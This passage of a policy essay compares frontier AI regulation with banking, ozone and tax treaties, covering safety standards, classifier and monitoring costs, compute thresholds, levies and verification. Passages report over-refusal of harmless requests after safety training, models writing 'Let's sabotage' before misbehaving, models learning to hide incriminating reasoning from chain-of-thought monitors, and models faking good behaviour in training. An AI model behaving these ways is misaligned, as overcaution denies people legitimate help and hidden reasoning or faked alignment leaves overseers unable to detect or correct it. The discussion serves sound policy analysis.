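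Honest disagreement could explain some of this, but there is evidence that banks also skewed their estimates in their own favour. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied German banks that were moving their loans to the new system in stages. Banks reported lower default risks for the loans they assessed with their own models, but those loans defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew of the extra risk. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that banks with less capital reported lower risks than other banks for the same loans.

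Supervisors didn't always see the danger either. In June 2007 the British regulator approved the models of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. The next month, the bank announced a 30% increase in its dividend because it would need less capital. By September its customers were queuing to withdraw their savings. The bank's main weakness was its dependence on short-term borrowing, but the approval had let it plan to pay out capital just before the crisis.

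The Basel Committee decided in 2017 to limit how much banks could reduce their capital requirements by using internal models. Once the reform is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Since minimum capital is 8% of risk-weighted assets, the bank's minimum rises from $4 billion to $5.8 billion. A regulator that lets AI developers estimate their own risk could impose a similar floor, though it would first need a credible standard estimate of that risk.

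The main penalty for a country that departs from the standards is a bad public grade. In 2014 the committee judged the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant", partly because they required less capital for loans to small businesses. The Union kept and later expanded this discount. Even so, the core capital ratio of large international banks rose from about 7% in 2011 to about 13% a decade later. Pressure from investors and tougher national rules also contributed, but common standards probably made it easier for each government to require more capital from its own banks.

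### When a rule can survive a refusal

Unequal treatment helped the Montreal Protocol but weakened the minimum tax. The Protocol gave temporary delays to countries that used little of the regulated chemicals per person. The tax exemption has no fixed end and benefits groups based in the United States, home to many of the world's largest multinationals. In an AI regime, giving states without frontier developers extra time to comply would add little risk, but exempting the United States would leave most frontier training outside the rule.

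The adoption procedure also mattered. The shipping charge needed a two-thirds majority in a single vote, so its opponents could concentrate their threats on one meeting. Countries adopted the minimum tax separately, and dozens had passed laws by the time the G7 conceded the American exemption. Most of those laws could stay in force. An AI levy that willing states adopt separately would be harder to stop than one that requires a global vote, although its coverage would be incomplete at first.

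These four cases can't establish a general rule about American opposition. Two of the refusals came under the same president, and the United States wanted the Montreal and Basel agreements from the start. Members can also proceed more easily without a large state when they still benefit from their own restraint. Countries that cut HFCs before the United States ratified still reduced warming, and countries that taxed multinationals still gained revenue. With frontier AI, members could gain much less if the most dangerous developers remained outside.

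### Differences from frontier AI

| Regulated activity | Available substitutes | Regulated producers or firms | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and using CFCs | Replacements for most uses within a few years | A small group of chemical companies | Limited to special uses |
| Running ships on fossil fuel | Cleaner fuels, but scarce and expensive | Owners of tens of thousands of ships | The treaty exempts warships |
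| Earning lightly taxed profits | None needed, since firms can pay the tax | Thousands of multinational groups | None directly |
| Lending with little capital | More capital or safer lending | Thousands of banks | None directly |
| Frontier training | No proven safe method with the same capabilities | A handful of developers | Potentially very high |

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could expect to sell replacements once governments restricted CFCs. Its customers wanted refrigeration and didn't much care which chemical provided it. With frontier AI, the capabilities that customers and governments want can also be the source of the danger, so a safer but less capable model may not replace the original. A developer that found a safeguard that preserved those capabilities might support a strict rule in the hope of selling the safeguard to its rivals. Smaller models can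 already replace frontier ones for many ordinary tasks, but they wouldn't satisfy a developer trying to get ahead of its rivals.

AI has few developers, which makes it more like CFCs than like shipping or banking. But CFC makers had much less to gain from being first, and none of their governments believed that national survival might depend on outproducing a rival. The shipping treaty can exclude warships with little loss of coverage because merchant ships burn most of the fuel. If an AI treaty excluded military programmes, governments could move their most dangerous training runs into them, where the rule would not apply.

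Violations and mistaken risk estimates would also be harder to detect with frontier AI. Scientists could measure traces of CFC-11 in the air from another country, but secret training leaves no such trace. Researchers could compare banks' predictions with actual defaults, but nobody can check a one-in-10,000 estimate of catastrophe against past catastrophes.

Frontier AI also changes faster than these agreements usually do. Scientists warned about CFCs in 1974, governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and developing countries had until 2010 to stop using them. To speed up changes, the protocol lets a two-thirds majority, including majorities of both rich and developing countries, tighten the limits on chemicals already covered if consensus fails. The change then binds every party without new ratifications. An AI treaty could allow safety limits to change in the same way. But a government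 that feared losing a military lead would be reluctant to join, because other states could later tighten the limits on its developers without its consent.

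## Whether developers may choose how to meet the standard

The Montreal Protocol capped each country's use of CFCs and let the country decide how to stay below the cap. A performance standard for frontier AI would likewise set a level of safety, such as the one-in-100,000 limit in the first section, and let developers reach it by any method. A prescriptive standard instead requires a particular method, such as filtering every answer a model gives. A process standard requires developers to write a safety plan and follow it, but doesn't set how safe the result must be.

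### Why free choice costs less

Suppose a standard requires two developers to cut the same risk by 90%, and each could do so with any of three methods. Developer A's systems answer millions of short questions a day. Developer B's systems work for hours on a few large jobs, so filtering is expensive for B but human review is affordable.

| Method | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering answers | $100m | $400m |
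| Extra safety training | $300m | $150m |
| Human review | $500m | $200m |

If both developers can choose, A filters and B trains, for a total cost of $250 million. If governments forbid filtering, A has to switch to training and the total rises to $450 million. Forbidding training instead adds only $50 million, because B can switch to human review. Forbidding human review adds nothing, since neither developer would have used it. The climate models showed the same pattern when carbon capture or nuclear power was excluded.

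Prescribing one method for both developers costs at least $450 million, and regulators would need to know all six costs to find the cheapest method. A performance standard doesn't require them to know any of the costs, and it gives B a reason to look for a better method. If B's engineers invent one that costs $50 million, B saves $100 million a year, assuming these are yearly costs, whereas under a prescriptive standard it saves nothing until governments change the rule.

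### What filters and monitoring cost

Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and, in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a newer version adds roughly 1% to computing.

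*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attributes the saving to screening conversations with a simple detector before using a larger classifier. The detector needs almost no extra computation because it reads numbers the model already produces internally as it writes an answer. In a month of real traffic, it passed about 5.5% of conversations to the larger classifier, which checked the question and answer together.

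| System | Extra computing (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal detector, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is clearer than the gain in safety. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the previous system's rate, they would have found between one and two, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The final system also refused slightly more requests than the two before it. The 1% cost covers protection against only one group of weapons.

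Monitoring AI agents seems to take more computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, although the share varies a lot between tasks. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and send suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and everything it has done. If staff can't rule out a likely breach of a critical security boundary within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Agents probably need more monitoring because they can do something dangerous through a long series of harmless-looking steps.

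### What safety training does to performance

Safety training that takes very little computing can still make a model worse at other tasks. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with suitable refusals, which took 10–15 minutes on eight chips. They then tested the model on mathematics, advanced science and 1,000 harmful questions it hadn't seen.

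| Safety training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Short, direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they left the model less accurate than it had been before its reasoning training (40.8%). The longer ones reduced accuracy by only 7 points, but half of the harmful answers remained.

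Researchers have since reduced this loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the remedies available then still left a slight loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) links the loss to training examples written by people or by other models. Rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own output improved average accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training on the short refusals.

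Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further in *SAVeR²* by correcting each training step. They calculate one change to the model that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. For example, if the reasoning change is (1, 0) and the safety change is (–3, 4), the corrected safety change is (0, 4). The correction protects reasoning only approximately, because the calculation is exact only for very small steps.

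Average accuracy in a medium-sized model was 73.8% after this training, compared with 73.4% before. In the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the score on a test of general knowledge fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. But a smaller model refused 22.3% of harmless requests after training, up from 4.7%. The tests used requests designed to look harmful, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower, but a developer that reported only accuracy would leave out this increase in refusals. All these models are well behind the frontier, where the losses could be larger or smaller.

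### Delay and staff

In the summer of 2026, while it improved security, OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of that type was still on hold on 18 August. The company says securing its research brought "great cost and delays" but doesn't give a sum.

Two idle weeks at a new 100-megawatt data centre would cost about $90 million, based on the Carnegie model's figures. The loss at each site would be smaller if the chips did other work, but a frontier developer may use several such sites.

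Testing looks cheap by comparison. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat Anthropic's final classifier system. At an assumed $200 an hour, their time would have cost about $350,000, excluding the cost of the staff who built the system and judged the results. If these figures are typical, a rule that makes developers wait for approval could cost far more than the tests. Regulators could reduce the cost of the delay by testing during training instead of at the end.

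### When tests can't show which method is safer

A performance standard depends on good measurement. Suppose two methods both pass the official test. One costs $50 million and leaves a one-in-1,000 chance of a $30 trillion accident, while the other costs $150 million and leaves a one-in-100,000 chance. A developer free to choose will buy the cheaper one. If experts have good reason to trust the more expensive method, requiring it would cost an extra $100 million and prevent almost $30 billion of expected harm.

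Safety tests can miss failures that appear when a model is used. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and added new tests and monitoring before restoring some of it. This case doesn't show which method a regulator should have required. A government that can't measure safety may also choose the wrong method and impose it on every developer.

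A process standard is a possible compromise. Several developers have written frontier safety policies that set out in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous without further safeguards. They promise to add those safeguards when a model reaches that point, or to stop. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, reviews complaints that these policies are too vague and too different from one another for outsiders to check. For example, OpenAI's policy referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase that reasonable people could interpret differently.

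Two developers could therefore follow their own plans faithfully and still impose very different risks. Pistillo wants standards bodies to list the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Developers would then share warning signs but could still choose their safeguards. He also wants developers to produce safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. An inspector can challenge such an argument even when no single test settles the matter, but doing so takes more expertise than checking for a prescribed filter.

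### When a cheap method damages another safeguard

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading these steps is a valuable way to catch dangerous behaviour. Models have sometimes written phrases such as "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving.

The written steps are useful evidence because the model often needs them. In the usual design, a model has a fixed number of layers of calculation for each word, so it can continue a longer line of reasoning only through the words it has already written. On hard enough tasks, the chain of thought serves as its working memory. Some relevant reasoning may still go unwritten, and easier tasks may not need any written steps.

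Developers can easily damage this safeguard. If they reward reasoning that looks safe, a model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and misbehave anyway. Rewarding shorter reasoning can remove steps that a monitor needs. New designs may also let models reason in internal numbers instead of text.

The choice can be hard. Sun and colleagues' method preserves accuracy well, but it also rewards the model for written reasoning that identifies harmful requests and contains nothing malicious. That may make the reasoning safer, but it is also the direct training on the chain of thought that Korbak and colleagues warn about. An inspector couldn't be sure that the model had become safer, because it might only have learned to write reasoning that sounds safe.

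The developer benefits from such a method, while inspectors and customers lose a way to check the model. A standard that tests only final answers would encourage developers to use it. A common restriction is easier to justify here than in the example of A and B, because the method leaves other people worse off. It would also protect developers that keep reasoning readable from rivals that give up readability for speed.

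Enforcing a restriction would require access to training records. OpenAI had a policy against grading the chain of thought but discovered that it had accidentally done so while training several released models. It found no clear loss of readability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside review from Redwood Research, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

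Korbak and colleagues think that some training on the reasoning itself might greatly improve safety, and that a firm commitment to the current form of the chain of thought could rule out such training. They therefore don't recommend protecting the chain of thought regardless of the drawbacks. A regulator could instead require reasoning to stay readable and let developers decide how, but it would need a reliable measure of readability. Until one exists, a temporary ban on the riskiest training methods would be easier to apply.

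### When everyone chooses the same method

Developers who are free to choose may all choose the same cheap safeguard. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

Dung and Mai compare seven methods for making AI follow human intentions with seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. The three methods that are easiest to add to current systems are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. These three share almost all their weaknesses. Two other methods avoid most of those weaknesses but are more expensive. Dung and Mai base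 the comparison on their own judgement and call it highly exploratory.

Adding a second cheap safeguard may reduce risk only slightly if both safeguards can fail for the same reason. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would both fail only 1% of the time if their failures were independent. If half of each one's failures come from a shared cause, both fail about 5% of the time. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness could not bring the chance that all of them fail below 5%.

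It is less clear that developers should use different methods. As the earlier example of ten developers with a shared flaw showed, a common method makes it less likely that any developer fails, but more likely that all of them fail together. Variety is better if the world could recover from one failure but not from several at once, while a common method is safer if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

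The danger of shared failure is therefore mainly a reason to require each developer to combine safeguards with different weaknesses. Developers could still choose which ones to combine, and the combination doesn't have to be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their internal detector and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the detector with a small classifier stopped more attacks than a more expensive pair of classifiers.

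### From principles to rules

Prescribed methods can go out of date quickly. A treaty written in early 2025 might have required separate checks on questions and answers, which Anthropic's classifiers used at the time. A year later, Anthropic had a system that added less than a twentieth as much computing. Under the treaty, developers would have had to keep the old system until governments agreed to an amendment.

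Prescriptions can also favour established companies. If a required method costs $100 million regardless of a developer's size, it takes 1% of revenue from a company earning $10 billion and 50% from a newcomer earning $200 million. A company whose method becomes the requirement also avoids the cost of switching, so it has a reason to lobby for that method. Performance standards can have the same effect if testing is expensive, though they let a newcomer use a cheaper safeguard.

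*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines how specific AI regulation should be. A principle might require frontier systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might specify exactly how to test for a dangerous ability. Rules are easier to enforce and make developers' obligations clearer, but they become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are more open to dispute.

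How specific a standard is and whether it prescribes a method are separate choices. A limit of one in 100,000 on the chance of an accident is very specific, but it lets developers choose how to meet it.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and having regulators and independent experts closely watch how developers apply them. They also say that governments should urgently build their own expertise, and that the requirements should become more specific over time, though some could be rules from the start.

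Schuett and colleagues' case depends on several assumptions. They think the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, many safety practices are still new, and developers are best placed to improve them. They also think developers need supervision because their interests differ from the public's. They assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's practices are adequate, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty. They accept that more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

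The assumption about regulators is the hardest to accept. A regulator without the expertise to write a good rule may also fail to notice a bad safety plan, especially if the developer controls most of the information. This makes it urgent for any country that starts with principles to follow the advice to build expertise.

Principles are also harder to apply internationally, because national regulators may interpret them differently or favour their own developers. A treaty may therefore need specific limits and common tests earlier than a national law does, even if it lets developers choose their safeguards.

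### Methods that developers can't obtain

A treaty may permit a method that some developers can't use, because its inventor keeps it secret or a government bars its export. In the example of A and B, B's cost rises from $150 million to $200 million if it can't obtain the training method. A ban on the method would raise B's cost by the same amount, but here relaxing the treaty's rule wouldn't lower it, because the treaty already permits the method.

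The problem is much worse if only one method meets the standard. Developers without it would have to stop training, and their governments might leave the treaty. They could also argue that the standard exists to protect the company that owns the method.

Using a published method can also depend on foreign technology. Sun and colleagues, most of them at Zhejiang University in China, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade answers while training DeepSeek's models. If the United States blocked access to models like GPT-4o, researchers in China could still read the method, but they would need another grader.

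The economic case for sharing safety methods is strong because one developer can use a method without leaving less of it for others. B would pay up to $50 million for the training method, because that is how much it would save over human review. If sharing cost the inventor less than that, a licence could leave both better off. If B would otherwise have trained without safeguards, the licence would also reduce the risk to everyone else. An international fund could pay for licences, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund helps developing countries pay for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals.

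Inventors and governments have some good reasons to withhold safety methods. As Dung and Mai note, training on human feedback makes models more useful as well as safer, so sharing it can help a rival catch up. Details of a filter can help attackers get around it. But developers can often publish the general design without releasing the trained filter or the exact settings. Anthropic did this with its classifiers, describing how they work and how well they performed without releasing the Claude models they depend on.

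Export restrictions need similar care because they can stop one state from sharing safeguards with another. After 2001, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but, citing legal restrictions, reportedly withheld the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. Pakistani officials also reportedly feared that American devices could contain a hidden off switch. Rival states might similarly fear a ready-made AI safeguard, so they would more easily accept a published design that they could build and inspect themselves.

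## What the rule is applied to, and how compliance is checked

A treaty can let developers choose their safeguards, but it has to specify what inspectors measure. Universal participation, uniform pricing and free technology choice all require an agreed unit, because states can't charge the same price for something they count differently. There are four main candidates for this unit.

| Unit | Who measures it | When | Link to danger | Main weakness |
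|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developer or data-centre operator | Before and during training | Weak | The same compute buys more capability each year |
| Capability | Developer or outside evaluator | Mostly after training | Closer | Tests can miss abilities, and developers can train for the tests |
| Estimated risk | Developer's or regulator's analysts | At any stage | Direct, if the estimate is right | Little evidence and a strong incentive to estimate low |
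| Revenue | Accountants and tax authorities | Yearly | Very weak | A company can earn little and still train a dangerous model |

### Compute as a first filter

The case for a compute threshold is mainly practical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts and that a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect small companies. The paper estimates the computing cost at about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶.

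An inspector can estimate the total number of operations used in training from the hardware or from the model. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, so 10,000 of them running for 100 days at 40% of that speed perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data, so a model with 120 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens also needs about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

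*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, lists agreement between the two methods as one way to verify a declaration. The two figures will rarely match exactly. The hardware figure would be 0.8 × 10²⁵ if the chips ran at 30% of their top speed, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and 1.3 × 10²⁵ if they ran at 50%, which is above it.

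Compute is a poor guide to risk, though. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with the model's abilities, and those abilities with risk. Suppose these relationships are linear, each correlation has a strength of 0.8, and nothing else connects compute to risk. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8³, or about 0.5, so compute explains only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

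For this reason, Heim and Koessler want compute used only as an "initial filter" for identifying models that need notification and closer testing. They argue that the cruder the measure, the cheaper and less final the requirement it triggers should be. A large levy on compute alone would go against this advice, which is another reason to base the charge on risk.

### Computation after pre-training

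Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. Later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, but such enhancements could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would.

Heim also co-wrote the Commission study that revised this advice a year later. Erben and colleagues found that the link between pre-training and capability had weakened, partly because developers were using more data generated by other models and letting models reason for longer when answering. They recommend counting all computation that directly changes the weights of a released model, with specific exclusions. They also suggest using the threshold only to identify the 10–20 most advanced models, because efficiency gains make it hard to track a fixed level of capability with a compute threshold.

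Two countries could adopt the same threshold and still cover different models if they count compute or cost differently. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) objects that rules proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would let developers leave substantial parts of their work out of the total.

Computation at the time of use is harder to include. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the existing thresholds impose no duties based on it. In the paper's illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one model may take only 10²⁴ in another that computes more for each answer. At the first section's hypothetical rate of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the levy would be $100 million for the first model and $1 million for the second, although both could do the same damage.

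This substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) expresses doubt that a model at the level of GPT-4 (2023) could make good use of 100,000 times as much computing per answer. It suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from extra computing during use. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds that if dangerous results need a lot of computing during use, they may be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already monitor.

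### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP to train today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. If *g* is 3, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years (10²⁶ today) | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
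|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

Researchers disagree about which row is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of roughly 2–6× a year, and Barnett cites estimates from 3× to 60×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found annual reductions of 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, but calls that method "quite unreliable".

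A threshold is hard to keep current partly because progress depends on scale and comes in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A threshold could therefore remain suitable for years and then become far too high after one discovery. An annual review might come too late, so a treaty should also allow emergency reviews.

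Hardware improves too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with threefold annual efficiency gains, this would cut the cost of a $70 million capability to about $4.6 million in two years. More states could then host dangerous training, so universal participation would have to include more of them.

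Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. A threshold meant to cover only the leading models would therefore have to rise 25-fold in two years, but one meant to cover every model above a fixed level of ability would have to fall to a ninth of its original value over the same period if efficiency tripled each year. If both started at the same number, the first would then be 225 times the second.

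The EU has already run into this problem. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. By the following spring, tens of models were expected to pass the existing threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to changing it, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

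Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to supervise only the leaders, but it is harder to justify if the aim is to cover models with the capabilities that worried legislators in 2023. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 matches one that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023. Better defences might still justify a higher threshold, since they can make a given capability less dangerous.

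### Measuring capability and risk

Capability is closer to what governments fear. An evaluator tests whether a model can, for example, break into a well-defended computer network, and compares the result with a limit set in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies currently rely mainly on such limits when deciding whether a model needs more safeguards. But these tests come too late to decide whether a training run may start. A developer may also be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable.

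A government could instead define capability relative to the best current models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a system as frontier AI if its performance on broad tests is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition doesn't become outdated as models improve, but it covers the same developers whether the leading models are harmless or extremely dangerous.

A compute threshold can also miss specialised systems. ESM3, a model used in biology, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still place it under the stricter EU rules, because the law lets the Commission designate models by their capabilities or impact.

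Koessler and colleagues consider estimated risk the ideal measure in theory but too unreliable to decide much in practice. Other industries do use it. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable.

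Frontier AI has no comparable record of parts, failures and near misses. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/*n*. To show from experience alone that the chance of catastrophe is below one in 10,000 per run, developers would need about 30,000 comparable runs without a catastrophe, or about 300,000 to show that it is below one in 100,000.

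Estimates must therefore come from expert judgement and models of how an accident might happen, and the developer usually knows the most about both. Under the levy on risk in the first section, reporting a chance of one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000 would save the developer $2.7 billion. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates.

One proposal is to use risk indirectly. A regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which abilities would push a model past that level, and then test for those abilities. Governments would first have to agree on how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safeguards may cost and how to treat uncertainty. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major legal framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

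### Revenue and the problem of what to tax

Revenue is the easiest of the four to audit, and efficiency gains don't erode it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should apply to large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Revenue is one way to decide which developers are large, and such a law could cover a company's internal work as well as its products. But a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would escape a revenue test, however dangerous its research was.

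A levy needs a better unit than a filter does, because an error in the unit changes what every developer pays. According to Faivre and Cen, a corrective tax must fall on something that authorities can observe, that is close to the harm, and that the taxpayer can reduce. None of the candidates does well on all three requirements. Authorities can observe revenue, but earning less doesn't make a developer safer. They can count compute, but it is a weak proxy for harm. Risk is the right thing to charge for, but they can't observe it.

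Physical inputs are only a partial basis for a levy. Data centres already meter their electricity, but Faivre and Cen note that it is hard to separate the electricity used for AI from that used for other computing in the same building. A tax on large AI companies' unusually high profits would be simpler and could pay for oversight, but it would not make an unsafe run more expensive than a safe one. Faivre and Cen also consider lower rates for systems that score well on safety tests. Both these rates and Jensen's discount for audited developers would depend on the quality of the tests.

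It is also unclear who should pay, since companies often build on one another's models. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes a proposal by the EU's AI Office for when a company that modifies a model takes on the original developer's duties. For models that pose systemic risk, the modification would have to use more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Office knew of no modification that large. Faivre and Cen suggest that governments could instead tax companies that market themselves as selling AI, but this would have the same gap as a revenue test.

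Any threshold gives some developers a reason to arrange their work so that it falls just outside the rule. A levy can weaken that incentive by charging only for compute above the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a rate of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a developer whose run just crosses the threshold owes $100 million if the levy applies to all of the run's compute, but very little if it applies only to the excess.

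### What current laws apply to

Existing laws combine these units in different ways, and none of the four below imposes a safety levy. Faivre and Cen note that Colorado, Illinois and other American states have their own AI requirements.

| Law | What it applies to | Main duties for frontier developers | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus others the Commission designates | Notify the Commission, test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
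| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties for developers earning over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
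| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever their compute | Follow content and data rules; services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment and an algorithm filing | Set by other laws; regulators can also suspend a service | August 2023 |

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the developer may contest this but bears the burden of proof. California and New York don't treat it as a frontier model. China's measures apply if the developer offers the model to the Chinese public, and would apply equally to a much smaller model.

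If the developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead, the model also exceeds the two American thresholds. The largest EU fine is $600 million, while California's is $1 million per violation. The 2026 amendments to the EU law also allow periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing infringements, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For this developer, that would be about $2.7 million a day. The amendments delayed many duties under the EU law, but not those for general-purpose models.

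The EU and California impose different duties as well as different fines. The EU requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. California mainly requires large developers to publish their own safety framework and follow it, so its law is closer to a process standard. Neither law sets a maximum acceptable chance of disaster.

Laws also differ on whether they cover models used only inside the company. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, while China's 2023 measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. Ansari reports that the EU law covers internal use with narrow exceptions, but that it is unclear how the duties would work in practice. The EU law exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where an international safety rule may matter most.

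The laws may also drift further apart. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the Commission can amend the EU threshold itself as efficiency improves, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. In 2025, President Trump revoked a US federal reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. However, Heim and Koessler cite an early draft of a broader Chinese AI law that also used training compute as one criterion for identifying "critical AI".

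### What inspectors can establish

A common unit is useful only if other states can check the numbers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes four approaches: human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, monitoring built into hardware, and protection for whistleblowers. In practice, inspectors would combine several kinds of evidence.

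| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's declaration | What the developer admits to training and testing | Whether the declaration is true or complete |
| Chip and data-centre records | The number and location of known chips, and roughly how much computing they did | Whether the model is safe, or what happens on unrecorded chips |
| On-site inspection | Whether a known site matches its records | Whether there are other sites |
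| Independent evaluation | What a model does in the tests | That the model has no other dangerous abilities |
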